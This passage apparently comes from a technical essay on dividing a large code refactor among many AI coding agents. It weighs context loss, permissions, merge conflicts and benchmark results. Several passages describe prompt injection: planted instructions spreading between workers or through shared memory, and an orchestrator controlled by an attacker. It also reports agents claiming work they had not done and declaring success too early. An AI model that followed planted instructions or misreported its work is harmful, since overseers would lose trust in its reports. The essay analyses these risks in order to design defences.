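3. The prover picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
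4. The debate continues on that subclaim, until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge.

If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could assign each of the two claims a 50% probability. The prover doesn't have the factors, so it can't reliably identify which probability is too low.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can always win, but only under stronger assumptions. The prover must be able to divide the problem into parts that it can solve, and the division must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused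 by an earlier definition of stability.

Many ordinary arguments about code are unstable. Suppose a prover argues that the refactor is correct because each of the 400 edits is correct. If the estimator gives each edit a 99% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are correct is

0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

A one-percentage-point doubt about each edit reduces overall confidence from near certainty to 1.8%. Overlapping tests would make the argument more stable, because a wrong edit would have to pass several of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that a prover defending a large code change should supply good test coverage, so that the case doesn't depend on any single test.

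When an argument has no stable division, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. This improves safety because the judge avoids being fooled, but the judge also learns nothing from correct arguments that are long and fragile. How many important questions have stable arguments is still unknown.

### Dividing thought and dividing permission

Dividing thinking and dividing permissions have some of the same problems. Someone has to draw the boundaries before knowing everything the work will involve, and someone has to combine the results, which often requires a wider view or wider permissions than any worker had. Parts that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. A worker who sees only one part of a harmful plan will have trouble noticing it, so a narrow view can help an attacker who controls the orchestrator.

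But they restrict different things. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a system in which each call solves a subproblem in its own context and returns only the answer. If x is everything the system has generated so far, Π(x) is the part that the model can see, with the condition that

Π(Π(x)) = Π(x)

so looking a second time reveals nothing more. The function Π determines what the model reads. It places no limit on what the model can do with its tools, which is the harness's job.

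Thinking can therefore be divided without dividing permissions. In the system built by Zhang and colleagues, each call may see a small piece of the input, but the main model's code can reach all of it and run whatever the programming environment allows. With one level of calls, the models that read the pieces have no tools, much like the quarantined model in Willison's design. Adding levels gives those models their own programming environments, so the extra levels that raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs also let more models run code. Zhang and colleagues leave sandboxing for future work.

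Iterated amplification divides the thinking during training and produces a single model, so by the time anyone uses the model, there may be no separate parts to give separate permissions to.

A system can also divide permissions without dividing the thinking. For example, one agent can plan every edit while the harness gives it write access to one file at a time. This avoids the errors that come from seeing only part of the code, but it exposes the agent to all the secrets and planted instructions in the code.

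In the refactor, the best arrangement probably differs from call to call. A model with no tools, as in the map-reduce pattern, will label some calls "unsure", and a worker may have to read several packages to find out what one of those calls is for. That worker needs to read much more of the code, but it doesn't need write permission, because it only has to return a label.

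## What a worker loses when it sees only its part

A worker in the refactor can have permission to edit the right file and still choose the wrong timeout because of lost context. Lost context is information that existed somewhere in the job and would have changed a worker's decisions, but never reached it.

Some of what a worker loses is plain fact, such as a scheduler setting that shows a billing script runs overnight. A developer may also have told the orchestrator that one database is about to move to slower hardware, and the orchestrator may have left that out of the task description.

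Workers also miss decisions that other workers make without stating them. Suppose one worker treats the timeout as the limit for a single attempt, while another treats it as the limit for all retries together. Either choice could be reasonable, but if neither worker records its choice, they can't make the two match. O'Reilly's *Why multi-agent systems need memory engineering* argues that agents exchange messages well enough but lack a shared understanding of what has happened and what the team has decided.

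A worker may not know the purpose of the job either. Perhaps the developers want timeouts because slow lookups have been tying up the web servers. A worker told only to add the timeout argument could give every call the longest timeout the configuration file allows. The tests would pass, and the servers would still hang. A worker that sees only part of the job may also be unable to judge whether the whole is acceptable.

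### The information argument

In principle, a worker that sees only a summary can't do better than one that sees everything the summary was based on. Let x be the full material, s a summary made from it, and y the right answer. The best possible success rates satisfy

Σₛ P(s) · maxᵧ P(y | s) ≤ Σₓ P(x) · maxᵧ P(y | x)

The left side is the success rate of an ideal worker that sees only the summary, and the right side is the success rate of an ideal worker that sees the full material. The inequality holds because the second worker could write the same summary and give the same answer as the first. Information theory has a more general version called the data processing inequality.

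Suppose the billing package contains ten calls to `fetch_record`, seven in overnight jobs and three in web pages. A worker told only that the calls belong to billing does best by treating them all as overnight calls, which gets seven right. It can get all ten right if it can also read the code that starts each call, or if its task description labels each call correctly. A short task description loses nothing if it includes everything relevant to the decision, but the orchestrator often can't tell in advance what will be relevant.

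A team can also hold all the facts and fail to combine them. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the important information was scattered among several agents. According to a Chinese-language account by 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than one agent with all the information. Making the agents more sceptical caused them to suppress correct dissent, and making them more open made them easier to manipulate.

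### Why seeing less can help

Real models don't make ideal use of everything they see, although the information argument is based on the assumption that workers do. Their decisions tend to get worse as their context grows, which developers call context rot. After hours of work, an agent's context may contain old error messages and abandoned ideas that distract the agent from the few lines that matter. GPT-5, for example, did better on the OOLONG benchmark when smaller models read the text in pieces.

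Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to its context, but the agent needs only 50 to 100 of them. A subagent can read the history and return just those. Anthropic recommends this when a lookup produces a lot of mostly irrelevant text and it is clear what to extract.

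A fresh context may also help an agent review code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses one agent to write code and another to review it. The reviewer starts with only the changes and reads other code as needed. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a set of changes proposed for the main codebase), and about 58% of those bugs are severe.

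Cognition attributes this partly to the reviewer's shorter context. But ZenML gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the writer's context, so the bug count doesn't show how much the separation helps. A second look might find many of the same bugs whatever the reviewer's context. UT Austin's *Orchestration patterns*, a set of course slides, suggests that separation may also help because a reviewer that didn't choose the implementation can criticise it without contradicting its own work.

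### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A worker can also do badly when it gets all the information, but only gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems, into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed the pieces over several turns.

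Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, performance stayed close to the full-instruction level, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Most of the decline came from inconsistency. The models' best runs got somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often answered before they had all the information, then relied on their own early mistakes.

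Newer models may handle this better, but the result suggests that giving a worker an incomplete task description and correcting it later is risky. If the developers mention the slower database halfway through the refactor, starting a fresh worker with a complete description may work better than adding a message to the old worker's context.

### The disagreement of June 2025

In June 2025, Cognition and Anthropic published apparently opposite advice within a day of each other. Cognition's post, by co-founder Walden Yan, was called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". The summary *Cognition / Devin* gives its two principles: agents should share full records of their work, not just individual messages, and every action carries implicit decisions, which can conflict.

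Yan gives the example of building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. An orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird. The first misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the real one. Giving both subagents the original request would help with the misunderstanding, but the bird and the background could still have different visual styles because neither subagent can see what the other has decided.

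Yan therefore recommended a single agent that works through the job in sequence. A later discussion, summarised in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), compared splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost as it is passed along.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports success with the opposite design. A lead agent divides a research question among subagents, which search separately and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. A language model scored the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

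The two companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Yan was mainly writing about coding, and Anthropic said most coding tasks were a poor fit for its design because the agents would need to share context. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* explains the difference by noting that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. If two researchers report overlapping or conflicting facts, a third can sort them out, but if two programmers make conflicting choices, their code may not fit together. In Anthropic's system, the subagents mostly did the reading, and the final report was written in one place.

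### What the companies have said since

Cognition now runs teams of agents itself. According to ZenML, it had concluded by April 2026 that these teams work best when only one agent writes and the others contribute intelligence. It also had a manager agent that could divide a week-long job among child agents and combine their results. This is hard to reconcile with having a single writer, because such a job may span ten pull requests and several children may be writing at once. The manager has to keep their decisions consistent. Cognition was still working on how a child agent could report a discovery that should change another child's work.

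Cognition's marketing has moved further than its technical advice. In April the company dismissed unstructured swarms as mostly a distraction, but its September funding announcement, *Do it all with Devin* (2026), describes engineers delegating work to "swarms of agents". In November it launched agents that can oversee software projects for days or weeks, as Shao (2026) reported in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*.

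Anthropic has become more cautious about subagents. Its *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. In one experiment, it assigned planning, implementation, testing and review to separate agents, which spent more tokens coordinating than doing the work. Anthropic advises dividing a job by the context each part needs, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests. For the refactor, this favours giving each worker a whole package over having one edit the code and another the tests.

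In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) went further and advised many companies to fold their subagents back into one main agent that loads skills only when it needs them. In comparisons at several companies, this design often produced better results than a team of subagents, and often cost less and ran faster. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one unnamed customer measured about twice the speed. This is weaker evidence about large coding jobs, because Anthropic was describing its own customers and its examples include agents that serve the public.

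Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel work, verification and "modular permissioning", or giving each agent different permissions. A company that merges its subagents into one agent may therefore gain quality but lose the boundaries between their permissions. Anthropic also still sells products that divide work among agents. In Claude Code Projects, launched in September 2026, a coordinator gives parts of a goal to separate coding sessions.

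### How much of the gain comes from spending more

Part of the 90.2% gain probably came from using more tokens. Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams of agents about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. A fair comparison has to let the single agent use as many tokens as the team.

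Tran and Kiela (2026) made that comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets*. They gave single agents and several team designs the same number of reasoning tokens, across three model families. On questions that require combining several facts, the single agent did as well as the teams or better. They relate this result to the data processing inequality, and expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly or when the team gets more computing power. Unlike those questions, the refactor involves hundreds of tool calls and much more text to read, so a single agent might lose more to context rot there.

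Anthropic's August 2026 experiments also show how a comparison can mislead. Agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, either independently or as a team of 45 that shared a forum. 冷眸 reports the results for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Arrangement | Flaws found | Output tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |
| Coordinated team | 266 | 27 million | about 100,000 |

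Within the core folders that the independent agents had been told to search, they and the team used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The team seems three times as efficient overall, but about half of the flaws it found were outside those folders. The independent agents found nine flaws that the team missed, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results.

The structure of the task matters too. ZURB's *Five agents is not a strategy* describes a Google Research test of 180 agent setups. Every type of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent on tasks whose steps depend on one another, but teams did up to 81% better on tasks that divide into parallel parts. The refactor has both kinds of work. Adding an argument in one package rarely depends on another package, but tracing a failure through a shared helper function usually does.

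### The conflict with least privilege

An agent gets much of its context by reading, so narrowing its read access directly causes some of the loss. Yan's advice to share full records is close to the opposite of least privilege, since sharing a full record also passes on any secrets and planted instructions it contains.

A grant covering exactly the files the worker needs would avoid the conflict, but the person or model choosing it would have to know in advance that the scheduler's settings determine the billing timeouts, and could then just tell the worker the answer. Restricting what a worker can read therefore does the most harm in the parts of a job that nobody understands yet.

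Because reading alone changes nothing, it is reasonable to set the limits on reading and writing separately.

### Fuller task descriptions

The easiest remedy is a better task description. The UT Austin slides recommend stating the objective, the expected output, the tools to use and the boundaries of the task. For the refactor, it would also help to state the purpose. If one sentence explained that slow lookups have been tying up the web servers, a worker would know why an overly long timeout is a mistake, without being given access to any more files.

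A program could also add facts to the task description. For example, it could run an ordinary search for the lines that call each function in a package and list them there. A worker without access to the scheduler's folder would then see that the scheduler starts a billing script. Comments on those lines could still contain planted instructions, so the program should remove the comments.

A worker's task description can't include facts that nobody has found yet, or decisions that other workers make after it is written. Workers can learn of those later decisions from a shared record, if someone keeps it accurate. Claude Code Projects keeps such context across its sessions. *Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) describes months of running a similar system by hand and warns that shared memory can preserve a decision after it has changed. Every session that relies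 on the same outdated fact will make the same mistake. If all the workers can write to the record, a worker that has followed a planted instruction can also mislead the rest.

### Wide reading with narrow writing

Another option is to let each worker read the whole repository but edit only its own files. With 30 workers editing four files each, write exposure stays at 480 file-steps. Read exposure for the 120 files rises from 480 to

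30 × 4 × 120 = 14,400 file-steps

which is the same as for a single agent with access to all of them throughout. A planted instruction in a shared file could reach all 30 workers, but the harness would still stop each one from editing files outside its package.

This recovers any fact recorded in the repository, but not what a developer said in conversation or decisions in another worker's unfinished copy. It is safe only if the repository contains no passwords and the workers can't send data out. CaMeL is much stricter, since its planner can't read tool results at all.

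A worker shouldn't read everything just because it has permission to. If each worker reads the whole codebase, context rot returns and the company pays for the same reading 30 times. Cognition's reviewer is a better example to follow because it starts with the changes and opens other files only when it has a reason to.

### Access on request

A worker can instead start with narrow read access and ask for more. This keeps most workers' access small, and each request records why the worker needed a file. The approach works if the worker notices that something is missing. A worker that sees an unexplained job name can ask for the scheduler's settings, but one that wrongly assumes a customer is waiting has no reason to ask.

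Cognition met a similar problem when it let a small model consult a stronger one. ZenML reports that the small model was poor at recognising when it needed help and what to ask. One proposed solution was to require at least one consultation per task. Cognition also found that broad questions, such as what to do next, worked better than narrow ones. If the small model hadn't read an important file, the most useful reply was to tell it to read the file and ask again.

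Agents don't always use the information they have. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user but shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four simulated environments, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Some food orders failed, and preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more of these failures than rerunning the task did.

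A harness in the refactor could apply the same idea by refusing an edit until the worker has viewed the code that starts the call. This would add a little reading to every edit, including the many that don't need it. But it would catch workers that are confidently wrong, which a system that waits for requests can't do.

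## Errors between agents working at the same time

Making a worker view the surrounding code before each edit helps only if that code stays the same. When 30 workers edit at once, each sees the codebase as it was at the start. By the time someone combines the results, one worker may have changed code that another relied on.

### Three kinds of conflict

Developers combine parallel work with a version-control program such as Git, which compares each set of changes with their common starting point. A text conflict occurs when two sets of changes alter the same lines in different ways. Suppose one agent adds the timeout to a call while another, working for a different developer, changes the variable in it:

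```
record = fetch_record(customer_id)             # starting point
record = fetch_record(customer_id, timeout=2)  # agent A
record = fetch_record(account_id)              # agent B
```

When two workers change the same lines differently, Git can't merge the changes automatically, so it marks the lines for someone to resolve. It usually does the same when the changes are on neighbouring lines. Workers that edited adjacent entries in the shared configuration file would therefore cause text conflicts even though their changes were compatible.

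A semantic conflict is harder to notice, because the changes merge without a text conflict and work alone, but fail together. In this example, agent A makes the timeout compulsory while agent B adds a new file that calls the function in the old way:

```
# agent A, in records.py
def fetch_record(customer_id, timeout): ...

# agent B, in monthly_report.py
record = fetch_record(customer_id)
```

After the merge, the monthly report crashes when it reaches that call. Some semantic conflicts produce no error. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a service in which one agent adds a cache of recently used prices and makes the existing update function clear outdated entries. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices directly in the database without clearing the cache, so the merged service can keep returning an old price.

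According to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), research on software merging makes finer distinctions, between textual, syntactic, build and semantic interference. These distinctions matter because an automatic code check could find the missing timeout before anything runs, but would be unlikely to find the outdated price.

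With contradictory requirements, the requests themselves call for incompatible edits to the same code. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, give the example of two requests about sorting, which might look like this in Python:

```
names.sort()                    # starting point
names.sort(key=str.lower)       # agent A: ignore capital letters
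names.sort(reverse=descending)  # agent B: allow descending order
```

Git reports a text conflict here, but choosing either version loses one requirement. Someone who knew both requests could write `names.sort(key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`, so "contradictory" is a rather strong word for these pairs. If two requests couldn't both be satisfied, better coordination between the agents wouldn't help, and a person would have to choose.

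### Two agents compared with one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Both agents start from the same code, and each must add a different feature. The researchers confirmed that every pair of features can work together, but in 77.3% of tasks the separate reference solutions conflict. Each agent works in its own container and sees only its own feature, though the two can exchange messages. Software then merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as indentation, and runs the tests for both features.

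Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some drop would be expected because more features had to work. But if features failed independently, the two-agent result would predict about 57% success with three agents and 47% with four, so the extra features would explain only part of the drop.

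Both models are now old. Mediratta and colleagues tested newer ones on ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of requests. Each pair combines a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems from existing projects, with a second request that another developer might make. Of the pairs, 85 are contradictory and 70 are complementary. In a complementary pair, the two changes have to agree on something they share, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary.

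The researchers tried three ways of combining the agents' changes, including a model that resolves conflicts, and counted a success if any of the three results passed the tests. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which they ran on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted roughly by price, relative to a single agent given both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: passed | Cost | Complementary: passed | Cost |
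|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator delegating each request | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Agent A, then agent B | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| A, B, A, B | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, aware but no messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| In parallel, free messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
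| In parallel, messages at checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |

In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's changes passed its own tests, but no combination of the changes passed both sets. Letting each agent run its own tests while it worked raised success only to 38%, compared with 98% for a single agent with all the tests. An agent's report that its tests pass is therefore weak evidence that the merged code works.

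The orchestrator's result is the most relevant to the refactor. The orchestrator did no programming, but it saw both requests before delegating them. Its success rate on contradictory pairs was only four percentage points below the single agent's, a difference of two pairs. The drop was larger with weaker models. Across six setups with open-weight models, the average success rate fell from 60% with a single agent to 46% with an orchestrator on contradictory pairs, and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones. Those orchestrators still did far better on contradictory pairs than parallel agents that had no information about each other, which averaged 19%.

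### Why another benchmark found almost no conflicts

Xia and colleagues looked specifically for semantic conflicts with a benchmark called STALE. It runs the same tests on each agent's changes alone and on the two combined. If F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with each agent's changes alone, and F_AB is the set that fails after the merge, the number of failures caused by combining them is

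|F_AB ∖ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

One part of the study used tasks from the history of Django, a widely used web framework. The researchers found 417 pairs of accepted pull requests that changed at least one of the same files and merged without a text conflict. Agents attempted the two tasks in each pair separately, starting from the same code. Only one of 834 runs showed interference.

An earlier version of the grading had suggested much more interference. It ran only an agent's own tests on that agent's changes, but ran both agents' tests on the merged code. If agent B's changes alone broke one of agent A's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like a conflict. Nearly all the apparent interference disappeared once the researchers ran the same tests on every version and discarded the agents' edits to test files.

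Another experiment used 12 real Django helper functions and made three separate changes to each: renaming it, adding a required argument or changing what it returned. Without seeing the change, GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the helper. The new code failed when combined with the changed helper in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

The two results fit together because they concern different parts of the same probability:

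P(conflict) = P(a dependency changes) × P(failure, given that change)

In the constructed tasks, one agent's change always broke something the other agent relied on, so the first factor was 1. The changes in each Django pair shared a file, but one didn't necessarily break anything the other relied on. People may also have made the changes compatible during development and review, and the selection had removed pairs with text conflicts.

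Neither figure measures how often agents conflict in ordinary parallel work before review. CooperBench and ParallACT can't measure that either, because they use tasks chosen to require coordination. Together, the results show that agents usually fail when someone changes an interface they rely on without telling them, but not how often that happens. In the refactor, all 400 calls depend on the changed function, but each worker's task description can mention the new argument. Changes made partway through the work, such as a new argument to a shared helper, are more dangerous.

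### What goes wrong between the agents

MAST is a taxonomy of 14 ways teams of language-model agents fail. It covers poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. All three could occur in the refactor. It would be a design flaw if the orchestrator assigned the same helper to two workers. Two workers that understood the timeout differently would be misaligned. And if every worker tested only its own package, no agent would verify the whole refactor.

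The taxonomy is based on teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some failures in the taxonomy, including lost conversation history and repeated steps, depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. Starting each worker with a fresh context could avoid some of these failures, although it makes misalignment more likely.

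Khatua and colleagues looked more closely at misalignment. They read the records of 50 failed CooperBench runs and assigned each failure to one of three causes:

- **Expectation (42%).** An agent had heard what its partner was doing but worked as if that code wouldn't exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. In one run, it said it had added a check at particular lines, but the check was missing after the merge.
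- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange information they needed. For example, one asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

In most of these failures, then, the problem wasn't a lack of messages. Assigning failures to these categories required judgement, and 50 runs is a small sample, but ParallACT shows much the same pattern. In 59% of the conversations about contradictory pairs, the Opus agents agreed concretely on names, function arguments or who would edit what. Runs sometimes failed even after the agents had agreed on a correct design, for example because each left the merging to the other.

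### Messages and taking turns

Agents in CooperBench spent up to 20% of their steps communicating. This significantly reduced text conflicts for most models but didn't significantly improve success for any of them. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had text conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for those that didn't. Khatua and colleagues suggest that communication reduced conflicts without improving success because dividing up lines of code is easier than agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed exactly where each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

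In ParallACT, agents had to check for messages themselves, and reading them late made the errors worse. Agents never read about a third of their messages, and read only 21 to 23% before their first edit. But faster delivery wouldn't be enough to prevent the errors, because agents in CooperBench also failed, even though each message was added to the recipient's context at the recipient's next step.

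Agents' success depends heavily on what their messages contain. In STALE's constructed tasks, a complete and accurate description of the other change rescued 89 of 108 runs. In ParallACT, giving each agent its partner's full request as well as a message channel raised success on contradictory pairs to 56%, at 2.74 times the single agent's cost. Most of those agents assigned the disputed code to one owner, and runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one. In 15% of conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

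Taking turns was simpler and used fewer tokens. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, success on contradictory pairs rose from 16% to 54%, with almost the same token use as working in parallel. Giving each agent another turn used more tokens without a clear benefit. The main drawback is that 30 workers taking turns lose the time saved by working in parallel. An orchestrator could limit the delay by having only the workers that depend on one another take turns.

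The second agent can also undo the first one's work. In 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs, the next agent removed at least half of the lines the previous one had just added. Showing agents the edit history raised the overall share of such hand-offs from 15% to 30%, apparently because agents mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. Passing on a full record may therefore do harm unless it also labels the changes as work on a different request.

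### Commitments that the harness checks

If agents break agreements or overlook them, the harness can take over some of the checking. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, propose a protocol in which agents can't send each other free messages. They communicate only through structured records, which the harness uses as follows:

1. A leader agent divides the project into modules and gives each module to one worker.
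2. A worker whose module others depend on records its interface, including the names, arguments and return values.
3. The harness creates placeholder code from this record, so other workers can start using the interface before the real code exists.
4. When the worker submits its module, the harness compares the code with the record and rejects any mismatch it can prove.
5. If the worker changes the interface, the harness finds the workers that registered a dependence on it. They can't finish until they have read the new version.

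Workers can also attach a finding to a particular function, file or folder. The harness shows it to any worker that later opens that code. This helps with lost context, because workers get the finding without having to ask for it.

Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks that involve building a repository from scratch. On average, code from a single agent passed 47.1% of the tests, code from a three-worker team using AECP passed 52.1%, and code from a team that exchanged messages freely passed about 41%. The AECP team was also 16.5% faster than the free-messaging team, but it used 46% more tokens than the single agent. On the easiest tasks of one benchmark, the single agent did best.

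The check on submitted code covers only what software can verify without running that code. In the refactor, it could reject a version of `fetch_record` that lacks the agreed timeout argument. It couldn't determine whether the timeout applies to one attempt or to all retries together, unless the two versions also differed in form. The harness ensures that workers read a revised interface, but they still have to adapt their own code correctly.

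Removing free messages also closes one route for attacks. In 20 cases, the researchers gave one worker malicious instructions to pass on. The instructions reached other workers in 19 cases with free messages and in none with AECP, because AECP removes that channel. The researchers didn't test instructions hidden in the structured records or in shared code, and a finding written in ordinary language could carry them.

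### Separate branches and shared documents

Programmers have long avoided overwriting one another's work by using separate branches, independent lines of changes that they merge later. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) presents CAID, a system that organises agents in the same way. A manager works out which parts of the job depend on others and assigns a part only when everything it depends on is in the main branch. Each worker edits its own copy of the repository and runs the relevant tests before submitting. If its changes conflict with the main branch, the worker has to resolve the conflict.

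Geng and Neubig also tested whether separate copies matter by having all the engineers share one folder, with instructions to stay out of each other's files. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on Commit0-Lite, where agents write Python libraries, and PaperBench, where they reproduce research papers.

| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1% | 57.2% |
| Team sharing a folder, with instructions | 56.1% | 55.5% |
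| Team with separate copies | 59.1% | 63.3% |

Instructions helped when the structure of the code made the boundaries clear. On PaperBench, where the manager had to work out the boundaries from a paper, a team sharing one folder did worse than a single agent. Giving each agent a separate copy worked better in both cases, but the team on Commit0-Lite cost about four times as much as the single agent and took more than twice as long. Performance on Commit0-Lite rose when the team grew from two engineers to four, then fell with eight.

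AECP's average test scores were 8.5% higher, in relative terms, than those of a system modelled on CAID. This doesn't show whether workers do better in a shared workspace or separate ones, because AECP also changes how they communicate.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) goes to the opposite extreme and lets up to five agents edit one file at once, as people do in an online text editor. One agent writes an outline with gaps, and the others claim gaps and fill them in. The software merges every keystroke by fixed rules, so all the agents end up with the same text and nobody has to resolve text conflicts.

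The agents had no merge failures in 600 runs on six small web-programming tasks, but they still produced semantic conflicts, such as declaring the same thing twice. It is unclear how often this happened. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and gives an overall rate of 5 to 10%, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5 to 10%. Working in parallel made some tasks up to 21.1% faster and others up to 39.4% slower. Each task involved fewer than 100 lines of code, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen in a repository with 30 packages.

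### What narrow write permissions prevent

Let Wᵢ be the set of files that worker i can change, and Rⱼ the set of files that worker j's code relies on. Two workers can have a text conflict only if

Wᵢ ∩ Wⱼ ≠ ∅

but worker i can cause a semantic conflict for worker j whenever

Wᵢ ∩ Rⱼ ≠ ∅

If the harness lets only one worker write to each file, text conflicts between workers can't occur. One worker's edits can still affect another's code, because code in one worker's files may call functions in another's.

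In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) tested a case where one agent renames an invoice field and changes it from dollars to cents, while another agent, working in a different file, writes code to add up invoices. The two sets of changes always merge cleanly, but the total is wrong or the code fails unless the second agent knows about the change. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined code worked in none of 15 runs without coordination. A vague warning that a teammate might be editing something didn't help. The code worked in all 15 runs when a planner told the second agent exactly what would change and merged the first agent's work before the second's.

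Muku also had the planner assign files so that no two agents edited the same one. In a check of five agents, none went outside its assigned files. Five is too small a sample to rely on, and the files in these tests came from a list written by hand.

Narrow write permissions would also prevent some well-meant mistakes. In STALE, agents that learned of a new required argument sometimes edited the helper function themselves, which caused a text conflict with the original change. An agent with write access only to its own file couldn't have done this. Narrow permissions help less with contradictory requests, since both require changes to the same lines. Giving the file to one worker prevents the text conflict, but that worker has to receive both requests or it will still satisfy only one.

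Narrow permissions can make semantic conflicts harder to notice. A text conflict shows that two agents have changed the same code. In ParallACT, 98% of the contradictory failures in which both halves passed their own tests produced a text conflict. When each agent has separate files, the changes merge without a text conflict, and only tests or a review of the combined code can reveal the problem.

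Narrow write permissions can also make semantic conflicts harder to fix. A worker in the refactor might find that a helper function in another package now requires a timeout. If the worker can write only to its own package, it can update its own calls to the helper, but it can't correct a mistake in the helper itself. It has to report the mistake and wait for another agent to fix it. It could also write a second version of the helper in its own package. The permissions would allow this and the worker's tests might pass, but the codebase would then contain two versions that could diverge.

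## The cost of putting the results together

A duplicate helper function would go unnoticed until somebody looked at the packages together. Looking at them together is part of integration, which means combining the results of subtasks and checking that they work as a whole. In the refactor, all 30 workers can finish their packages and still leave a codebase that doesn't run.

### Merging, checking, repairing and stopping

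Merging the 30 sets of changes into one copy of the codebase is the quickest part of integration. If each file has a single owner, a program such as Git can do this in seconds. Checking takes longer because it means running the full tests and reviewing the combined changes. Semantic conflicts usually appear only during these checks. Somebody then has to fix each failure, and the cause may be in a different package from the test that failed.

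Repairs can introduce new faults. If each repair has a chance q of creating another fault, clearing F faults takes an average of

F / (1 − q)

repairs. Twelve faults would take 15 repairs if one in five created a new fault, and 24 if half did. Each round also needs another run of the full tests, so the team needs a rule for when to stop. For example, it could call in a developer if the number of failing tests hasn't fallen for two rounds.

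Cursor, the company behind the coding agent of the same name, used a separate judge agent in one of its systems for running large teams of agents. After each round, the judge decided whether the work was complete or needed another round. A separate judge makes sense because the agents that did the work may report success too early. Cursor says the system's design solved many coordination problems, but later found that it had a bottleneck.

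### How errors accumulate

Suppose the refactor has 120 steps, one per file, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30

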